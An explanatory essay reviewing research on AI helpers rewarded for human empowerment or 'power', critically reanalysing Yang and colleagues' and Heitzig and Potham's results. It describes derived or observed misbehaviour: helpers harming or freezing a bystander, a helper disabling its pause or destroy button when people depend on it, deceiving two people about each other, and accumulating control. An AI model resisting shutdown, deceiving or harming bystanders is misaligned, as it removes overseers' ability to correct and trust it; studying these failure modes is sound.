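Yang and colleagues tried four rewards, including measures of both choice and empowerment, and the harm was statistically significant with each of them in all four layouts. They also made 110 versions of the layout with the push-and-pull helper by moving the goals and a key. The helper trained on empowerment harmed the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the helper from pushing the box into the bystander's way. These results leave little doubt that the harm is real in this layout. But the 110 versions share the same walls, boxes and starting positions,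 so they provide little evidence of how common such layouts are.

### Harm in random layouts

To find out how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts of 5 by 5 cells for each set of abilities. They compared a helper rewarded for empowerment with one that infers the helped agent's goal, using a helper that acts at random as the baseline.

| Helper's abilities | Layouts with harm, empowerment reward | Layouts with harm, goal inference |
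|---|---|---|
| Walks around and moves boxes next to it (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Has no body and moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Has no body, moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

When the helper could freeze the bystander, the helper that inferred goals harmed the bystander in almost all layouts, while the one rewarded for empowerment did so in about a quarter. This is probably because a moving bystander can get in the helped agent's way. A helper that has inferred the agent's goal gains by freezing the bystander whenever this lets the agent reach the goal sooner.

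Freezing the bystander usually adds little to the helped agent's empowerment. From the middle of an open 5 by 5 grid, an agent can reach 21 cells within three steps. A nearby bystander blocks only one or two of these, and it still occupies a cell when frozen. Freezing helps more if it keeps the bystander out of a hallway that the helped agent needs, which would explain why the helper rewarded for empowerment learned to freeze in the hand-designed layout.

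Yang and colleagues report disempowerment in 27 to 96% of layouts, but most of these rates are weaker evidence of harm than that range suggests. They count any drop in the bystander's total empowerment, however small, and don't test whether the drop in an individual layout could be due to chance. They also estimate empowerment from random simulations, so even two identical helpers would get slightly different totals, and each would score higher about half the time. A trained helper that had no effect on the bystander would therefore seem to disempower it in about 50% of layouts, or usually between 40 and 60% in a sample of 100.

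Only the 96% is far above that range, and the 61% is barely outside it. The 31% and 27% are clearly below it, so compared with a random helper, those helpers benefited the bystander more often than they harmed it. The other rates could mean no effect, but they could also mean large harm in half the layouts and large benefits in the other half. The average size of the change would be more informative than the share of layouts with a drop.

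The comparison between the two rewards doesn't depend on the 50% figure. The differences between 31% and 58%, and between 27% and 96%, are much too large to be due to chance, but the differences for the two walking helpers are not. So at least for helpers without a body, rewarding empowerment seems less dangerous to bystanders than inferring the goal.

The choice of reference also affects the rates. If a random helper freezes the bystander with one in twenty of its actions, the bystander spends nearly a fifth of its time frozen. A trained helper that never froze anyone could then block the bystander's way often and still look harmless by comparison. A reference helper that did nothing would avoid this, but if it had a body and started in a hallway, it would block the hallway for the whole episode.

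### Rewarding both agents' empowerment

An obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the reward. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) introduced joint empowerment so that agents trained together would react to each other instead of relying on their partners' habits. The method adds a bonus to the team's task reward, equal to the maximum mutual information between the agents' joint action and the next state. In a test where three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding, the bonus raised the success rate from 80.5% to 95.9% and cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%. The agents were all working on the same task, so none of them was a bystander.

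Yang and colleagues use the name for something slightly different, the sum of two separate terms:

(helped agent's effective empowerment) + (bystander's effective empowerment).

They trained helpers on this sum in the 106 versions of the hallway layout where the empowerment reward had led to harm. They report that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the other 48%. But their appendix counts 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, so the two percentages may be swapped.

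The split also makes the result look more precise than it is. The first group was chosen because the bystander's empowerment rose, so its average had to rise too, and the second group could include layouts with real harm even though its average change was insignificant. The result over all 106 layouts is better evidence: the bystander had significantly more empowerment with the remedy than with a helper rewarded only for the other agent's empowerment. Compared with a random helper, the bystander's empowerment was about 2% higher in the first group and 0.6% lower in the second, so the remedy mostly brought the bystander back to where a random helper would have left it.

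The helped agent also lost a significant part of its task reward under the remedy, while the bystander's task reward rose. Yang and colleagues conclude that joint empowerment may not be a good objective for a helper meant to serve one person. In an earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) were more optimistic, describing extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another.

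The helped agent's loss may not be a fault of the remedy, since some of what that agent lost had been gained by harming the bystander. In the original hallway layout, both agents still did better than with a random helper. But the helped agent's loss there is hard to reconcile with the claim that stepping aside would have helped it just as much as pushing the box. If that claim were true, a helper trained on the sum should have stepped aside, and the helped agent would have lost nothing. Either the helper didn't find the best policy, or stepping aside isn't quite as good for the helped agent as pushing the box.

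Adding up the two terms doesn't rule out harm either. A helper trained on the sum would take 2 bits from the bystander to give the other agent 2.1, whereas a helper trained to give extra weight to whoever had less might not. The designer could weight the bystander's term differently. *Be Considerate* (2021) had already proposed agents that consider the future welfare and agency of others, with different weights for different individuals or groups. A low weight on the bystander might preserve more of the help, but Yang and colleagues' results are for equal weights. With many bystanders, the helper would also need to know what actions each of them can take, which Yang and colleagues consider potentially unrealistic.

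### Harm that empowerment doesn't measure

A bystander can lose access to its goal and keep nearly all its empowerment. Suppose it can reach 20 cells, and the helper puts a box on its goal cell. On a deterministic grid, its empowerment falls only from log₂ 20 to log₂ 19, a loss of 0.07 bits, but it can't earn another point until the box moves. The helper that can freeze the bystander can also cover goals this way. Conversely, closing off a room the bystander would never have entered can count as a large loss of empowerment.

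The same problem affects joint empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove, for a helper and one person, that an interface can offer unlimited empowerment over things irrelevant to any goal the person might have. A helper trained on the sum could therefore block a bystander's way and make up for it by giving the bystander control over something useless.

Yang and colleagues' estimate assumes that the other agents move at random. It therefore accounts for a box that is already in the way, but not for a trained helper's tendency to step in front of the bystander whenever the bystander approaches a door. This could make the measured harm too low.

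The bystander's frozen policy could bias the results in either direction. The bystander learned to move around a helper that acted at random, so it couldn't learn to deal with one that keeps blocking the same hallway. A person would probably take another route, move the box or complain, any of which could reduce the harm. But a person might also give up on the hallway and stay away even after the helper had cleared it.

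## Rewarding the ability to reach goals, for one person or many

Empowerment measures how much difference a person's actions make, not whether they can get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four possible goals and three time steps. One helper blocks all four goals but gives the person seven switches that don't affect them. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, and the person has 9 bits of empowerment. Another helper freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they want. This gives only 3.7 bits, so a helper that maximised empowerment would block the goals and provide the switches.

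In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose rewarding the helper for people's ability to reach goals rather than for their empowerment, a proposal they reworked in 2026. They object that empowerment ignores goals and people's mistakes, and gives no way to weigh one person's power against another's. Their helper considers many goals each person might have and uses a model of how the person would act with each one, but it still doesn't try to find out what anybody wants.

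### From goals to bits

A goal g is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person has an apple. The person's capability C_g(s) measures how well they could reach that goal from state s:

- It is 1 if s is in g.
- It is 0 if the game has ended in a state outside g.
- Otherwise it is γ_H × E[C_g(s′)], where s′ is the next state and γ_H is the person's discount factor.

The expected value is calculated as if the person acts the way the model predicts for someone who wants g. Capability is therefore the probability that they would reach the goal if they wanted it, discounted for delay. With γ_H = 0.99, a person's capability for a goal they would certainly reach in three steps is 0.97.

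Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

W(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. For example, without discounting and with goals only about the final outcome, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has two capabilities of 1, so their power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Another person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, has four capabilities of ½. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so this person has 0 bits. With ζ = 1, the sum would be 2 and both people would have 1 bit.

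Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions that they think a measure of power should meet.

| Condition | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|
| Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to; more capability means more power; goals that are equally attainable in two states don't affect which state ranks higher; unreachable goals add nothing | Power depends on a sum over goals of some function f(C) |
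| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f curves upwards |
| Discounting all capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking | f(C) is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two independent games is the sum of the powers over each | The logarithm |

The conditions leave some choices open. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the discounting in the capability formula is the simplest choice that fits, and they prefer ζ = 2 mainly for symmetry.

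The third condition also has a flaw. Every state must fulfil at least one goal on the list, so some capability is always exactly 1. No state can have all its capabilities discounted, so the condition never applies. This matters little for one person because, without discounting, the condition about independent games is enough to force the same formula.

### How it relates to channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham prove a link to channel capacity, the original definition of empowerment, for a person who makes a single choice. Suppose every outcome is a goal and the person always picks the action most likely to lead to the outcome they want. With ζ = 1, individual power is then at least as high as channel capacity. With a larger ζ, it is at least

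max [I(A; S) − (ζ − 1)H(S | A)],

where the maximum is over the person's action probabilities and the second term is a penalty for remaining uncertainty. For the two coin tosses, channel capacity is 1 bit and the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, so with ζ = 2 the bound is 0, which is also the person's power.

The bound fails for people who make mistakes. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a channel capacity of 1 bit, however badly they choose. If they pick the outcome they want 73% of the time, as a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would, their individual power with ζ = 2 is only 0.1 bits.

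The two measures also rank situations differently when people choose perfectly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, and treated every outcome as a goal. The average rank correlation between channel capacity and individual power (with ζ = 1) was 0.58, so the two measures ranked about four out of five pairs of situations in the same order. These situations favoured agreement because they contained nothing like the useless switches.

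### Several people

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW_h(s)),

where the sum runs over all people h, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much the least powerful matter. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 and 5 bits. The sum is ½ + 1/32, so P is about 0.91 bits. If they have 3 bits each, the sum is ¼ and P is 2 bits. Simply adding up their power, as Yang and colleagues did with the helped agent's and the bystander's empowerment, would give 6 bits in both cases.

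The conditions behind this formula include treating everyone alike, ignoring an extra person whose power is unlimited, and favouring transfers from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. The derivation of the exponential form again relies on a condition about discounting that never applies, and here the other conditions aren't enough to derive it. The exponential form would follow if Heitzig and Potham assumed directly that taking the same number of bits from everyone never changes a ranking.

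The formula gives special protection to a person's last choice. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person with 1 bit can offset reducing someone from 1 bit to 0, but gains to two such people can if each ends up with more than 2 bits. In general, gains to 2^ξ − 1 others with 1 bit each cannot offset that loss, so protecting one person against gains to 1,000 others requires a ξ of about 10.

If a helper divides resources between two people and each unit is worth one bit, it divides them equally. It may divide them unequally if each extra unit is worth more than the last. Suppose m units are worth m² bits and there is one unit to share. The helper minimizes the sum of 2^(−bits) over the two people. Giving everything to one person makes this sum 1 + ½ = 1.5, while an equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit and makes it about 1.68. The helper therefore gives everything to one person.

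The formula also behaves oddly when the number of people changes. One person with 3 bits gives P = 3, and adding a second person with 3 bits lowers P to 2. If people who died dropped out of the sum, a death could therefore raise the helper's score. A designer would have to keep counting the dead or find another way to compare populations of different sizes. Heitzig and Potham mention that problems of population ethics are likely to arise, but don't try to solve them.

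### The long run, and a helper that doesn't maximise fully

The helper cares about power over time as well as now. If P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on are the population's power at successive steps, Heitzig and Potham define long-term power as

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γ2^(−ηP₁) + γ²2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ],

where γ is the helper's discount factor. The positive numbers η (eta) and ρ (rho) set how much it dislikes changes in power over time and uncertainty about power. The conditions allow other forms here, including plain averages, and Heitzig and Potham chose the ones that penalise inequality over time and risk.

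The objective is easier to understand when ξ, η and ρ are all 1. The helper then tries to minimise the expected discounted total of 1/N over all people and steps, where N = 2^W is a person's effective number of attainable goals. Going from one goal to two reduces 1/N by ½, while going from 100 to 101 reduces it by only about 0.0001.

The helper doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It takes each action with a probability proportional to

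(E[2^(−L(s′))])^(−b),

where s′ is the state that follows and b sets how strongly it prefers better actions. Heitzig and Potham want b to be finite because their measure will almost certainly miss something important about power, and a helper that maximised it fully might drive whatever it misses to an extreme.

One person without any power can make this kind of helper almost indifferent to everyone else. Suppose it can give someone either 5 or 10 bits, with b = 5 and only the next state counting. If that person is alone, the quantity the helper tries to keep low is 1/32 for 5 bits and 1/1,024 for 10, so it chooses 10 bits practically every time. If there is also a second person in a permanent coma, who has 0 bits whatever the helper does, the values become 1.031 and 1.001, and it chooses 10 bits only 54% of the time. A larger b would make the helper more decisive but would also remove some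 of the protection b was meant to provide.

### Orders, confirmation and off switches

Heitzig and Potham use a small example to show why the helper would follow orders. The helper can do task A or task B, and the person wants one of them and has two buttons to press. If the helper commits to what each button does and the person always presses the right one, the person can be certain of reaching either goal and has 1 bit of power. If the helper does A without asking, only one goal is attainable and the person has 0 bits. If it obeys the buttons but the person doesn't know which is which, each goal has a 50% chance, and with ζ = 2 the person has −1 bit. The helper therefore explains the buttons and then obeys.

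This depends on the person's competence. With ζ = 2, someone who presses the right button with probability c has log₂(2c²) bits, which is positive only if c is above about 71%. If the person is less accurate than that, the helper scores higher by choosing a task for them.

The helper may also ask for confirmation. Suppose the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and every order or confirmation takes one step. If the helper obeys at once, it does the wrong task 10% of the time. If it asks once and starts again whenever the answers differ, the error rate falls to about 1%. With γ_H = 0.99, the capability for each task is 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two, so the helper asks once. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham concluded that it would ask twice, because their formula left out the time taken by the final, successful round. They corrected this in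 2026.

The helper is much more cautious when harm is irreversible. In one example, it can give a person who can attain 100 goals a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person slightly more power, because they might want to take it. But with γ = 0.99, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the helper provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step. That seems sensible for the pill, but the same calculation applies to any option that adds one goal and carries a small risk of leaving the person with almost none, so the helper would be very protective.

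Whether the helper accepts being switched off depends on how much people rely on it. Suppose a person can attain 100 goals while the helper runs, and a working pause button adds one more, pausing the helper. The button lowers the penalty per step from 1/100 to 1/101, a gain of about 0.0001. If the person could still attain 90 goals without the helper, Heitzig and Potham find that the helper leaves the button working as long as the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 11 per step.

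But if the chance is 1%, the same formula implies that the helper disables the button whenever the person could attain fewer than about 49 goals during a pause. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham put this threshold at about 1 goal, which the formula doesn't support. Losing half their options during a pause is enough for the helper to disable the button, whereas Heitzig and Potham had concluded that it would do so only if people had very little power without its help.

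The helper is even less willing to let anyone destroy it, since that loss is permanent. If the chance of destruction is 0.1% per step, it leaves the destroy button working only if the person could attain at least 92 goals without the helper. At 1%, it always disables the button. A helper trained this way would therefore be less willing to accept correction when people depend on it more. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the helper assume that it might break down at any time, which would give it a reason not to let people become so dependent.

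### Deception and power for the helper

The objective can also reward deception. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who each have a single goal and must decide whether to cooperate. The table gives their chances of reaching their goals.

| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
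| Neither cooperates | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. If the helper convinces each of them that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate and each has a 75% chance of success. If their beliefs are correct, one is certain to succeed and the other has a one-third chance. The helper deceives them both because it prefers the result that doesn't leave one person far behind.

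Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour, but they say it isn't clear that such beliefs are undesirable when they increase people's power. The deception in this example makes the outcome more equal. But people who discovered it would have good reason to distrust the helper, which needs to be believed because it establishes what orders and buttons mean.

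The helper could also gain power without trying to. In another example, it opens boxes of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of them. It hands over the readable switches because they give people more power, but keeps the rest because handing them over would take time and help nobody. With each box, the helper gains control over more of the world than the people do. Its reward neither favors nor penalizes collecting the unreadable switches.

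### What the helper has learned in practice

Nearly all of these results come from calculation rather than from training a helper. Heitzig and Potham's proofs about confirmation, commitments and off switches cover very small games. Their claims about sharing resources, following social norms, deception and gaining power are hypotheses in the 2026 version, although the 2025 version includes worked examples.

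Heitzig and Potham ran one learning experiment in 2025, on a small grid with one helper and one person. A locked door blocked the person's way to a goal that the helper didn't know. The helper treated every open cell as a possible goal and used Q-learning, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and b = 5. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

This experiment shows that a helper can learn a useful sequence of actions from the reward, but it tests little of what is new in the proposal. It included only one person, so it couldn't test how the helper weighs people against each other. Heitzig and Potham also don't compare their helper with one trained on choice or empowerment, and on this grid the measures are very similar. When every cell is a goal and the person walks straight to it, individual power is a count of cells, with nearer cells counting for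 more.

The discount factor γ_H then has much the same role as the look-ahead horizon, so the new measure still leaves the problem of choosing how far ahead to look. In the earlier layout with a room of nine cells and a dead-end corridor, the count at γ_H = 0.99 is 8.7 if the helper keeps the person in the room and 10.2 if the person is at the tip of the corridor. The helper therefore has no reason to block the corridor. At γ_H = 0.7, the counts are 3.4 and 2.1, and a patient helper that expected the person to stay at the tip would block it.

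In 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating the measure in larger environments and testing it. The paper doesn't appear to have come out by that autumn.

### Which goals count

The helper doesn't need to know a person's goal, but its designer has to decide which goals are possible and how finely to divide them, and this can change what the helper does. Suppose it can either install a lamp with 16 colours or unlock the front door. If the designer lists every colour as a separate goal, the lamp gives the person 4 bits and the door gives them 1 bit, for the goals of being inside and outside, so the helper installs the lamp. If the designer lists only "light" and "dark" for the lamp, both options are worth 1 bit and the helper has no reason to prefer either.

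Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest making every state a goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. But the result then depends on how the helper's model divides the world into states, as it does when a helper counts grid cells. They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the helper watches. This would stop the lamp's colours from outweighing the door, but the helper would again have to infer the person's goals.

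A helper that can influence the list of goals has an even stronger incentive to get it wrong, because it could fill the list with goals people already reach easily. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, warn that a helper could game the choice of goals in this way, but leave the analysis to a separate manuscript. They don't claim that individual power is a safe objective on its own.

### How people make mistakes

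The helper's behaviour also depends on its model of how people choose. Heitzig and Potham show this with a helper that decides how many options to offer a Boltzmann-rational person, where each option fulfils a different goal. A helper that maximised channel capacity would offer as many as possible. Theirs offers about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

because beyond that point the extra mistakes outweigh the extra options. With ζ = 2, this is 19 options for a person with β = 3 and 147 for a person with β = 5.

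Heitzig and Potham say this avoids overwhelming people, but the menus are still very long. With ζ = 2, a person who faces the recommended number of options gets the one they want only about half the time, for any β that isn't very low. The designer would have to set ζ to about 10 to raise this to 90%. The ζ they recommend therefore leads to far more mistakes than most people would want from an assistant.

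The menus become much worse if the helper's model is wrong. A helper that assumes β is 5 when it is actually 3 offers 147 options, and the person gets the one they want 12% of the time. With the correct model, it would offer 19 options, and the person would succeed 53% of the time.

The helper could improve its model by watching people, but only for the goals they pursue. To calculate individual power, it also has to predict how well they would pursue goals they have never had.
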